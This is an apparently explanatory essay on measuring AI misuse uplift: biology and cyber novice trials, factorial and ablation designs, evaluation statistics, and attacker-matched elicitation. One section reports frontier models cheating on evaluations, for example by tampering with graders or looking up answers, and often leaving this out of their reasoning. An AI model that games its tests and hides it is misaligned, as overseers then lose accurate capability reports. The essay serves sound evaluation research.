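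To get more from their data, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and individual skill. They chose this analysis after the low completion rates had weakened the planned one. For a typical task of this kind, they estimated that people were 1.42 times as likely to succeed with models, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The probability of any benefit was about 86%. (The interval for the primary endpoint also happens to end at 2.62, but it starts at 0.24.)

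The 1.42 estimate is for one hypothetical task. For the whole core sequence, the same statistical model gave 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. This second estimate is more relevant to a threat that requires all three tasks. Both estimates are more precise because the model assumes that results on one task are informative about the others.

### Poor technique or poor advice?

The trial does not show whether participants failed mainly because they lacked manual skill or because the models misled them. This matters for judging newer models, because better advice can correct a wrong choice of materials but may do little for someone who keeps contaminating the samples.

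There is evidence for both explanations. In the cloning task, people with models requested materials sooner than those without, but requested the correct materials at about the same rate, because the models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and reagents. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that SecureBio and the research organisation RAND analysed the participants' transcripts and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and that 2026 models were more accurate. But both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video demonstrates technique better than text does.

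Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that a lack of tacit knowledge is weak protection because the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. They rely on their own group's laboratory experience. The trial supports them in part, since more than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. But only nine of 153 participants completed all three core tasks, so basic skills were still a serious obstacle over eight weeks, though a patient attacker could practise for longer.

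### 4.7 times the odds of a feasible plan

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a much larger effect on written work. Non-experts wrote laboratory protocols for viral recovery, the process of recreating a virus, using either frontier models or the internet alone. Those with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, with an interval of 2.8 to 7.9. AISI scores such protocols on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means an essential component is missing. Its researchers tested selected protocols in a laboratory to check that the scores were meaningful.

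Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported that models made success "almost five times more likely". That confuses odds with probability. The odds of success are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, so if 20 people in 100 succeed, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives 1.175, which corresponds to about 54 successes in 100. Success is then 2.7 times as likely. The same odds ratio can mean quite different changes in probability, as these invented cases show:

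| Success without the model | Success with 4.7 times the odds | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 4.5 |
| 20% | 54% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 |

Even an increase from 20 feasible plans to 54 may not produce more finished work. Suppose five of the 20 people who could write a plan unaided also have the skill to carry it out. If none of the 34 who need the model to write one has that skill, the same five people finish with or without the model. If those 34 are as skilled as the first 20, about 13 or 14 people in total finish with the model. To tell which case applies, an evaluator needs to know how planning ability and practical skill are correlated in the population of interest.

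AISI's result is therefore compatible with the Active Site trial. A person can write a plan in an afternoon, but the trial's participants had eight weeks to search, make mistakes and try again, which gave the internet group time to catch up.

### Novices attempting cyberattacks

Cyber trials don't need a laboratory, but their participants can still get stuck. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues (2026) studied "script kiddies", low-skilled attackers who usually rely on other people's code. The 38 novices in the study made 101 attempts at eight tasks, using either code generated by mid-2025 models or the internet alone. Those with the code got 0.88 of a step further on average (interval 0.16 to 1.71).

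The group with the code completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks, but a second analysis, which compared the effects task by task, found no statistically significant difference. It estimated a 59% chance (interval 46% to 72%) that a randomly chosen participant with the code would do better than one without, where 50% means no difference. The importance of an extra step also depends on which step it is, since an attacker who gets from the second step of six to the third still fails, while completing the last step makes the attack succeed.

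AI had much less effect on complete attacks. In RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, half of the participants had access to models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. RAND found mostly insignificant uplift on three attacks that participants had to carry out from start to finish. Almost nobody completed the harder ones, with or without AI. As in the biology trial, success rates this low in both groups can't show how much the model would help someone with slightly more skill.

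### Could software or a remote laboratory supply the skill?

The Active Site participants used general chatbots and did their own bench work. A different configuration might require less from the user in designing the work, carrying it out or correcting mistakes.

Specialised biological software helps mainly with design. AISI found that agents with web search and bioinformatics software could retrieve genetic sequences from online databases, even when they weren't told which ones they needed. The agents still struggled to design a complete plasmid (a circular piece of DNA), making errors such as joining sequences in the wrong order. AISI still thinks this help could cut the design work from weeks to days.

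Models trained directly on genetic data can go further. The 16 working bacterial viruses in the case CSIS described came from the genome models Evo 1 and Evo 2, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The Greek news site enikos.gr reported that Stanford synthetic biologist Drew Endy told the New York Times chatbots have so far had a relatively limited effect on biosecurity risk, but that this could change as specialised biology models develop. Such models may most help people who already have a laboratory and know how to use it.

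A remote or automated laboratory could replace the user's manual skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a system at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn plain-language requests into molecular biology experiments and run the equipment. People still built the laboratory, prepared the reagents, replaced supplies and dealt with some equipment failures. The demonstrations used only DNA and RNA, not living cells, and did not test whether novices could do dangerous work.

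Such a laboratory could greatly change the effect of better plans. In the invented example, 20 people in 100 wrote a feasible plan without the model and 54 with it, but only five in each group could carry it out. If everyone could send their plan to a laboratory that completed half of the feasible ones, 10 would succeed without the model and 27 with it. The model's uplift would rise from zero to 17 percentage points, although the model had not improved. The laboratory is a moderator here, but would be a mediator if the model helped people get access to it. The example assumes that the laboratory accepts every order, but its operators could refuse suspicious ones, much as companies can screen orders for synthetic DNA.

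Live guidance could help a novice recover from mistakes. AISI reports that by mid-2025 models outperformed experts on questions that combined text with photographs of laboratory problems. It also reports that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who interacted with it more were more likely to succeed. For cell culture, Hong and colleagues found no relationship between success and the amount of text a participant's models produced or the number of images the participant uploaded. About 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded an image.

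Neither pattern shows the effect of more guidance, because participants chose how much help to ask for, and motivated people may both ask for more help and work harder. Researchers could measure that effect by randomly assigning some participants to a system that monitors their work and prompts them when something looks wrong.

### Trials age before publication

The Active Site trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. Four new frontier models came out while it was running, according to METR. Participants received GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before. As of autumn 2026, nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. Rodriguez and colleagues used newer models to reassess the advice in the 2025 transcripts, but their study does not show what people would do with better advice.

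Evidence from cybersecurity suggests that a result can become outdated quickly. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* discusses capture-the-flag challenges that people had earlier attempted in eight hours, using August 2025 models as chatbots. RAND now says that users with no cyber expertise can solve all of these challenges in less than an hour if they can install Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Both the models and the way people used them had changed, so the comparison can't show how much each change contributed. It does suggest that an agent that can write and run code can replace much of the skill a chatbot user would need.

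METR's essay proposes laboratory trials about twice a year, each covering several models, with cheaper tests in between. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, within the cost range of leading biology benchmarks, but it took four people more than a year. The essay argues from this that skilled staff are a greater constraint than money. Its proposal also assumes that developers can strengthen safeguards if a later trial reveals a problem, which they cannot do for copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

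Repeated trials would be worthwhile if their results changed estimates of risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a future version of the trial found a fivefold uplift, the probability of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high. They expected risk to rise less than proportionally with novices' success in the laboratory.

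### Can a harmless task predict a dangerous one?

Every ethical trial uses a proxy, so its value depends on how well success at a safe task predicts success at a harmful one. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes describing tasks by shared features and calculating how similar they are. Those features might include how much manual precision is needed and how soon a mistake becomes visible. Researchers would then check whether results on one task predict results on similar tasks they had not used to build the prediction. The paper suggests that the proxy should explain at minimum more than a quarter of the variation in those results.

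The Active Site trial shows why one proxy may not be enough. The same people worked on both tasks in the same laboratory and with the same models, yet the estimated risk ratio was 1.25 for cell culture and 0.85 for cloning. Chance could explain the difference, but a trial of cell culture alone would have looked more worrying than a trial of cloning alone.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* also suggests predicting the uplift of new models from their benchmark scores:

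predicted uplift = β₁ × score on benchmark 1 + β₂ × score on benchmark 2 + …

Researchers would estimate the weights, β₁ and β₂, from earlier human trials and run a new trial when the prediction crossed a warning level. This would be faster than testing every model on people, but there are too few laboratory trials to estimate the weights reliably. The relationship may also be nonlinear. Suppose a task has ten steps, a novice follows the model's instructions exactly, and one wrong instruction ruins the work. If each instruction has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 11%. If each has a 95% chance, it is 60%. A linear formula fitted to models that are about 80% accurate could therefore badly underestimate the uplift from models that are about 95% accurate.

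## How can an evaluation separate the effects of several factors?

Project Naptime changed so many things at once that its results can't show which of them raised the scores. A factorial experiment can separate the effects because it tests every combination of factors. With two tools, the evaluator runs the model with neither, with each one alone and with both. Many evaluators instead do an ablation study, which takes fewer runs. They start from the full set-up and remove one part at a time.

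### Choosing the factors and the configurations

The threat model determines which factors are worth testing. For a lone attacker with a laptop and a subscription, an evaluator might vary the browser, the terminal and the computing budget, and leave out fine-tuning. *HEPTABench* (2026), a framework for testing agents on particle physics, separates six factors that evaluations often mix together. These include the model and its settings, the material it receives at the start, the program that runs its sequence of steps, its tools, and the provider. The provider matters because two companies that offer the same model may add different instructions or handle long texts differently.

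The number of configurations grows quickly with the number of factors. Six factors with two settings each give 64 configurations. With 20 tasks and ten attempts at each, the evaluator needs 12,800 runs, which would cost $128,000 at $10 a run. To halve the cost, the evaluator can test only the 32 configurations in which an even number of factors are switched on. These include the configurations with everything on and everything off, and they still separate the effects of single factors and of pairs from one another. However, if an effect appears only when four particular factors are all on, the evaluator can wrongly attribute it to the other two.

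Configurations should differ only in the factors under test. In Naptime, adding one sentence to the instructions greatly changed a small model's score, so an evaluator who rewrites the instructions for each tool may mistake their effect for the tool's.

### Why removing one tool at a time can mislead

Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*, ran a full factorial experiment on a harmless task. GPT-5.2 translated 400 mathematical statements from textbooks into Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. The researchers varied three tools: error messages from the Lean compiler, a search tool for looking up definitions, and draft translations from a smaller, fine-tuned model. They kept the general instructions the same and changed only the list of tools. The table gives the share of translations that two AI judges,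 Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 itself, both rated as faithful.

| Other tools | Without compiler messages | With compiler messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.75% | 61.25% |
| Drafts | 24.50% | 58.75% |
| Search | 33.00% | 62.00% |
| Drafts and search | 36.00% | 60.50% |

An ablation study would start from the full set-up, at 60.5%. Removing search lowers the score by only 1.75 points, so search looks almost useless. Yet search on its own raised the score from 19.75% to 33%. The compiler's messages supply much of the same information, so search adds little once the model has them. If this were a dangerous task, a developer who relied on the ablation might restrict the compiler, leave search available and be surprised by how much the model could still do. (The 19.75% comes from a single answer, while the other set-ups allowed many steps, so some of the gain credited to search may come from the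 extra steps.)

If two tools are perfect substitutes, removing one at a time won't show their effect. Suppose a model succeeds 10% of the time with no tools and 40% of the time with either or both of two tools. If the model starts with both, removing one changes nothing, but removing both cuts success by 30 percentage points.

The main effect of a tool is its average effect over all settings of the other factors. Zhang and colleagues found main effects of 32.3 points for compiler messages, 6.8 for search (95% interval 3.6 to 10.0) and 0.9 for drafts (−2.1 to 4.0). Search added about 12 points without compiler messages and 1 point with them, so its average describes neither case well. Evaluators should therefore publish the result for every configuration as well as the averages.

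Cost often prevents evaluators from testing every combination of factors on the models that matter most. In *ClawsBench*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) tested office agents with and without two additions, a set of reference files and a prompt of general rules. They ran all four combinations for some of the cheaper models, but tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 only with both additions or neither. For those two models, the results therefore measure the combined benefit of the additions but not how much each contributed.

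### Estimating an interaction

In the four-rate example used earlier to define direct effects, attacks succeed 1% of the time with neither the model nor tools, 4% with tools alone, 2% with the model alone and 30% with both. The interaction is the difference between what tools add with the model and what they add without it:

interaction = (30% − 2%) − (4% − 1%) = 25 points

If the two effects simply added together, success with both would be 5%. An evaluator who added each one alone would see gains of 3 points from the tools and 1 point from the model, and might dismiss both. An ablation study would instead overstate the effects. Removing the tools lowers success by 28 points and removing the model lowers it by 26, which add up to 54, although the gain from both together is only 29.

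To see how precise such an estimate would be, suppose each rate comes from *n* independent runs. (The runs without the model are attempts by people.) The standard error is:

standard error = √[sum over the four cells of *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*]

With 100 runs per cell, the standard error is about 5.3 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 15 to 35 points. The 30% cell contributes roughly three quarters of the variance, so extra runs are most useful there.

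Estimating an interaction as precisely as a main effect takes more data. The main effect of tools in this example is 15.5 points, give or take 5. The margin for the interaction is twice as large, so an evaluator would need four times as many runs to reduce it to 5 points.

Researchers who look for interactions in too little data can find ones that don't exist. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five scaffold components, using a small model on a question-answering benchmark. A formula with one term per component explained 92% of the variation in scores, and adding a term for every pair raised this to 94%. But when the researchers left out each combination in turn and predicted its score from the rest, the simple formula explained 87% of the variation and the one with pair terms only 75%. Their conclusion that developers can assess components independently is too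 broad for a test of one small model, and the compiler and search tool in the Lean experiment are a clear counterexample.

### When a hundred runs are not a hundred pieces of evidence

The interval of 15 to 35 points assumed independent runs, but evaluators usually run the model on each task many times. Suppose a test has two tasks, and a model always solves one and never solves the other. After 50 runs on each, its score is 50%, and the usual formula gives an interval of 40% to 60%. Those 100 runs are strong evidence of how the model does on these two tasks, but very little evidence of how it would do on a third.

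A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs on the same task. With ten runs on each of ten tasks and a correlation of 0.5, the 100 runs provide about as much information as 18 independent runs. If each cell of the four-rate example used its own ten tasks, the interval for the interaction would widen to roughly 1 to 49 points.

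Using the same tasks in every configuration helps, because a task that is hard in one is usually hard in the others. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends comparing configurations task by task, which cancels the noise they share, and reporting an interval for the difference. Some uncertainty about tasks remains because a debugger, for example, may help with some tasks but not others.

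Hierarchical models handle these layers together. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, present AISI's framework for evaluations in which runs belong to tasks and tasks belong to subject areas. A simple version for tools and computing budgets would be:

log-odds of success = average + tools + budget + (tools × budget) + task difficulty

The statistical model estimates how much tasks vary in difficulty and uses that to adjust its estimate of the success rate on each task, a method called partial pooling. If an AI model succeeds in both of its two attempts at a task but 30% of the time on other tasks, the estimate for that task falls well below 100%. After 50 successes in 50 attempts, the estimate would stay close to 100%. A fuller version would also let the effect of tools vary from task to task.

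In one demonstration, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. Pooling all the answers gives about 78%, which is close to the reasoning score mostly because there were more reasoning questions. Luettgau and colleagues' method estimates overall performance at about midway between the two scores. This is better than weighting each subject by its number of questions, but an evaluator of misuse might reasonably give more weight to whichever skill the attack requires.

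Luettgau and colleagues also suggest that two models perform equivalently if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule is unsafe because a model tested only a few times has a very wide interval, which could contain almost any other model's. A safer test is to choose the largest difference that would not matter, such as 2 points, and check whether the whole interval for the difference between the models lies between −2 and +2 points.

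An interaction can also disappear on the log-odds scale. A tool that always multiplies the odds of success by four has no interaction on that scale, yet it adds 3 percentage points to a 1% success rate and 21 to a 10% rate. Evaluators should convert the results to percentage points before using them to estimate risk.

Hierarchical models are useful when each run is expensive, and Luettgau and colleagues recommend theirs even for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. But with so few, the results depend heavily on the assumptions the analyst starts with. The software described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* reports no statistics for samples smaller than 15.

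### The best of ten scaffolds

Suppose an evaluator tries ten scaffolds, each with a true success rate of 20%, and gives each one 50 runs. The standard error of each score is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 50), or 5.7 percentage points. The highest of ten such scores is on average about 1.5 standard errors above the true rate, so the best scaffold will score about 29%. The evaluator might report that careful elicitation raised success by 9 points, when the whole gain was due to chance.

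Trying many scaffolds is still worthwhile, because some really are better and an attacker may try many too. But reporting the score used to choose the scaffold is a mistake, because luck can inflate it. Evaluators can instead set some tasks aside, choose the scaffold without them, and then test it on them once. In this example, the winner's score would fall back to 20% on average. Fresh runs on the original tasks would also remove the luck, but only new tasks can show whether the scaffold is tailored to the original ones.

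Li and colleagues wrote their prompt of general rules after studying 1,200 pilot runs on 40 tasks. Many of those tasks apparently also appear in the final benchmark of 44, so the prompt may help less on other tasks.

Testing many interactions can also produce false positives. Six factors form 15 pairs. Even if none of the pairs interacts, there is a 54% chance that at least one 95% interval will exclude zero, assuming the estimates are independent. Researchers can limit this risk by pre-registering their analysis, which means publishing the plan before they collect the data.

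### What happened when a scaffold removed the answer options

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) is one of the largest factorial studies of scaffolds, and it was pre-registered. It put 2,617 questions to six models in four configurations, giving 62,808 observations. The questions measured bias, truthfulness, refusal of harmless requests and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user). These are safety behaviours, so the study doesn't show how scaffolds affect dangerous capabilities.

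In one configuration the model answered directly. The others let it reason in steps with simple tools, had a second copy criticise its answer, or used map-reduce, which splits the question into parts for separate copies to answer and then combines the results. Gringras analysed 60,112 of the observations. Most of the excluded observations were 2,000 answers from the wrong version of Gemini, an example of why *HEPTABench* tells evaluators to record the provider and the exact model.

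Models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when they answered directly and 68.6% with the map-reduce scaffold, a drop of 7.3 points (interval 6.4 to 8.1). The other two scaffolds each lowered the rate by 0.8 points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as too small to matter.

A scaffold's effect can depend heavily on the model, which these averages don't show. On sycophancy, map-reduce changed the average by only 0.4 points, but the share of safe answers fell by 16.8 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and rose by 18.8 points for Llama 4. Someone about to deploy Opus 4.6 with map-reduce would be wrong to ignore the scaffold, even though scaffolds explained only 0.5% of the variation in results across the whole study.

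Much of the fall with map-reduce came from the format of the questions. Most were multiple-choice, and when the scaffold split a question up, the model copies working on the parts almost never received the answer options. Gringras therefore tested a version that restored the options, using 200 of the questions on bias and truthfulness.

| Safe answers out of 200 | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored | Share of loss recovered |
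|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Across the five models, restoring the options recovered about 60% of the loss. The estimates for single models are imprecise. For GPT-5.2, the interval runs from 4% to 67%. In the first version of the paper, from February 2026, Gringras attributed 40% to 89% of the loss to question format and the rest to "genuine alignment effects". Gringras dropped that split in the October version. This was right, because restoring the options also changed the instructions that the copies received, so the remaining loss could have several causes. The same correction applies to any experiment in which researchers repair one part of a scaffold and attribute the rest of the loss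 to the model.

A separate experiment compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions. Safe answers were more common in the open-ended version, by about 5 points for bias and 20 points for sycophancy. However, a program marked the multiple-choice answers and an AI model judged the open-ended ones, so the comparison mixes the effect of the format with the effect of the marking.

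Another weakness is that Gringras built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested. When Opus 4.6 is excluded from the results, the fall with map-reduce is 5.6 points, so the main result does not depend on that model.

### When tools corrupt the score

A tool can raise a model's score by helping it do the task or by letting it get credit without doing it. For example, a browser lets the model look up published answers, and a terminal may let it tamper with the program that grades its work. Evaluators call this cheating, whether or not the model intends to deceive.

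Suppose a model solves 20 of 100 tasks without internet access. With internet access, it solves 25 honestly, cheats on 10 and fails 65. If the evaluator counts cheating as failure, internet access adds 5 percentage points to the score. If cheating counts as success, it adds 15. If the evaluator discards the 10 cheating attempts, the score is 25 out of 90, and internet access adds about 8 points. Any of these estimates could be wrong, because the model might have solved some of the 10 tasks honestly if it had not found a shortcut.

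When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June, its estimate of the model's time horizon at a 50% success rate depended heavily on how it counted cheating. The estimate was 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40) if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. If attempts that involved cheating were discarded, the estimate was 71 hours (13 to 11,400), because several of the most informative long tasks had no data left. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

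METR also believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats. If so, the rate of cheating could differ between the cells of a factorial experiment, and that difference could look like an effect of the scaffold.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that every model it examined tried to cheat on some of its cyber tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models and that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of its runs. The rate of attempts did not consistently rise or fall as models became more capable. AISI detected the attempts with an AI monitor that can miss some, so the rates are lower bounds. Many attempts fail, so the rates do not measure how much cheating inflates a score.

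Asking the models about their cheating was unreliable. They described it as wrong less than half the time, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. AISI therefore has people review the transcripts behind its published capability results. It says that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated those results, though this assurance can't cover cheating that the reviewers missed.

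A configuration error made one of AISI's tasks impossible, and the model kept trying to get around it. Evaluators could include a few impossible tasks on purpose, since any recorded success on one would reveal a fault in the test. They can also use unpublished tasks and prevent the model from accessing the marking program.

An estimate of misuse risk should still take cheating into account, because attackers do not have to follow a test's rules. A model that breaks into a system outside the exercise has failed the set task but may have shown a skill that the threat model includes. An evaluator should record such cheating separately instead of adding it to the score, since a weakness in a test computer may have no equivalent in a real target.

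### What access do outside evaluators need?

An outside evaluator can vary only what the developer allows. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, classify access by what evaluators can do with the model, what they learn about it and how long they have. For the factors discussed here, the main requirements are:

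| What the evaluator wants to test | What the developer must provide |
|---|---|
| Tools, prompts, scaffolds and budgets | Access to query the model, with limits high enough for many runs |
| Refusals and filters | A version without refusal training, and the ability to switch filters off |
| Fine-tuning | The ability to train the model on the evaluator's own data |
| The developer's own scaffold | Details of its design and settings |
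| Cheating | The model's full written reasoning |

OpenAI gave METR several of these for GPT-5.6 Sol, including the raw reasoning, a "railfree" version of the model and a guide to setting up its coding scaffold. AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it left both out of its analysis of what models write when they cheat.

Developers have reason to limit access, because an evaluator who can fine-tune a model or study its filters could leak information that helps attackers or competitors. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of this risk by keeping the model on their own servers and using temporary accounts, activity logs and confidentiality agreements. But such agreements can restrict what the public learns. OpenAI, for example, had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR reports that it did not change its conclusions as a result,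 but acknowledges that OpenAI could have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information.

Time may be the tightest limit. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Finishing the experiment with 64 configurations and 12,800 runs in a week would require more than 1,800 runs a day. If one person spent ten minutes checking each transcript for cheating, that would take over 2,100 hours, or about a year of full-time work. It would be more realistic for the developer to run the full experiment and publish the results for every configuration, while outside evaluators repeat a random selection of configurations with tasks the developer has never seen.

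## How hard should evaluators try to match an attacker?

Nobody can test every configuration of a model, so evaluators must decide when they have tried hard enough. They can try to find the most the model can do under any set-up, or what a specified attacker could get out of it with a given amount of money, skill and time. In a hypothetical case, a model solves 10% of a set of cyber tasks with a free scaffold and $20 of computing per task, and 60% after specialists spend three months and $2 million on it. The success rate is at least 60% by the first standard, but by the second it may be 10% for a lone criminal and 60% for a state.

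### Can a test show what a model cannot do?

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can set a lower limit on a model's capabilities but never an upper one. A success proves that the model can do the task, but a failure may only mean that the evaluators chose the wrong prompt, tools or training. Evaluators have no principled way to check whether they chose the best ones. Barnett and Thiergart cite GPT-4 Turbo, whose score on buffer overflow tests rose from almost nothing to 100% in Project Naptime. They also cite in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a skill from material in its prompt. A model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task might succeed once someone gives it the right examples.

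Failed tests can put an upper limit on the success rate of one configuration, but not on what the model could do with the next scaffold somebody builds. For example, if a configuration fails 300 independent attempts at a task, its success rate is probably below 1%, since a rate of 1% would produce at least one success about 95% of the time. Barnett and Thiergart go slightly too far, though, when they deny that failed tests are strong evidence. If several skilled teams fine-tuned a model, gave it good tools and still failed, that would be considerable evidence that an ordinary criminal would fail too.

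For misuse they accept a more modest requirement. Human attackers can use only the abilities that humans manage to draw out, so evaluators only have to be better at elicitation than the attackers are. A developer's own evaluators have an advantage because they can use a version of the model without safety training and fine-tune it freely. That advantage mostly disappears if someone steals the model's parameters or the developer publishes them. Evaluators can probably outdo amateurs, but a state may have more money and expertise, and its abilities are secret, so evaluators can't easily check whether they are better at elicitation than it is.

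### The case for specifying the attacker

Goemans and colleagues call the absolute limit of a model's capability "an increasingly elusive target". Searching for it takes more resources as models use larger computing budgets and more elaborate scaffolds. They prefer a question that they say developers increasingly ask: "what capabilities can an actor with given resources elicit over a given timespan?" Evaluators can finish answering that question because they can stop once they have used as much time and as many resources as the attacker could. Goemans and colleagues concede that a developer may still not anticipate everything outsiders will do with its model.

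To match an attacker, evaluators need a good description of one. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, provides a usable example. It describes a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals that spends several months and up to €1 million on one operation and already owns major infrastructure for cyberattacks. The Code uses this description to define the outsiders that developers should protect their models from, but an evaluator could also use it to set the budget for a capability test.

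One experiment can sometimes serve both standards. The evaluators build the best set-up they can, record the success rate at every level of spending, and read off the result for each attacker's budget. This accounts for differences in attackers' computing budgets but not in their skill. If specialists built the scaffold, the success rate at $20 shows what an attacker with $20 could do using that scaffold, which is relevant only if the attacker can get a copy.

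### Five ways to improve a cyber agent

An attacker can get more from a given budget than a standard test suggests. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an attacker could improve an agent with a small amount of computing. The study excluded outside help from stronger models or human experts because it would be hard to tell whether the model or the helper had created the risk. This left five methods for improving the agent.

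| Method | What changes | When the attacker pays for computing |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | The agent starts the task again after a failure | During the attack |
| More rounds | Each attempt can run for longer | During the attack |
| Prompt refinement | The model rewrites its instructions after each failure | During the attack |
| Self-training | The attacker fine-tunes the model on its own successes at practice tasks | Before the attack |
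| Workflow refinement | The model redesigns the agent's sequence of steps | Before the attack |

The value of each method depends on whether the attacker can start again. Wei and colleagues call an environment non-stateful if the attacker can reset it or work on identical copies, as when someone studies a program on their own computer. A stateful environment keeps a record of what has happened, like a login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords. Repeated sampling and prompt refinement need a non-stateful environment. An attacker with a single chance has to do most of the preparation beforehand.

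Wei and colleagues ran the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct in an existing scaffold for capture-the-flag challenges. They drew the challenges from InterCode CTF (tasks from a competition for high school students), NYU CTF (200 tasks from a university's annual competition) and Cybench (40 tasks from four competitions). By default, the agent made 12 attempts at each task, each with up to 20 rounds of interaction.

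They scored most of the results with pass@*k*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts. If the agent makes *n* attempts at a task and *c* of them succeed, the estimate for that task is:

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*, so the fraction is the probability that *k* attempts picked at random from the record are all failures. If 3 of 12 attempts succeed and *k* = 5, the fraction is 126/792, or 16%, so pass@5 is 84%. Raising the observed failure rate of 75% to the fifth power and subtracting the result from 1 gives 76%, but this shortcut gives estimates that are too low on average. The score for a whole benchmark is the average over its tasks.

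The formula can't account for successes too rare to appear in the recorded attempts. If an agent's true success rate on a task is 5%, it has a 54% chance of failing all 12 attempts, which would make the pass@*k* estimate zero for every *k* up to 12. An attacker who could try 100 times would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

### What $36 of computing bought

Adding attempts or rounds raised the success rate, but by less each time. Extra rounds did little when the agent kept issuing the same command. Prompt refinement worked better than trying again and required only one more model call per attempt.

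Fine-tuning the model on only 33 of its own successful attempts improved its performance on new tasks from the same collection. Longer training on the same examples raised its first-attempt score on the practice tasks but made its solutions less varied, so it did worse over many attempts. The best version of a model can therefore depend on whether the attacker has one chance or many, and an evaluator who tests only first attempts may choose the wrong version for an attacker who can try repeatedly.

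Wei and colleagues then fixed the budget at eight hours on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, at a total cost of less than $36. The agent's first-attempt success rate on 36 InterCode tasks that they had kept out of training was 58%. Within the budget, the best method raised this rate by more than 40% in relative terms, to at least 81%, or about eight more tasks.

The baseline counts a single attempt, while the improved score counts success over several attempts, so an attacker who can't retry would not get the full gain. Wei and colleagues also picked each method's best result on the same 36 tasks they used to report it, so some of the gain may be luck. But the budget was tiny. At the same price, $1 million would buy about 220,000 hours on the chip, nearly 28,000 times as much computing as the study used.

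The model dates from 2024, so the 40% figure is weak evidence about current systems. A newer model may already solve most high school tasks at the first attempt, which would leave less room for improvement. The gain could be larger on harder tasks, since AISI found that newer models benefit more from extra compute. The finding most likely to last is that a single fixed set-up understates what a persistent attacker could achieve. Wei and colleagues compared seven earlier evaluations, including the developers' own reports on o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and none had used prompt refinement, self-training or workflow refinement.

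They recommend that evaluators at least increase the number of attempts and rounds until the score stops rising, and show that it has stopped. This was reasonable advice for their model but may be impossible to follow for newer models, whose scores were still rising at 50 million tokens in AISI's tests. If evaluators specify an attacker, they can instead stop at the point where that attacker would run out of money.

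### Evidence from a real campaign

A Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Anthropic's Claude Code and used it to carry out cyberattacks in an espionage campaign, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Goemans and colleagues cite the case as an example of systems gain, the improvement that comes from additions such as tools and scaffolds.

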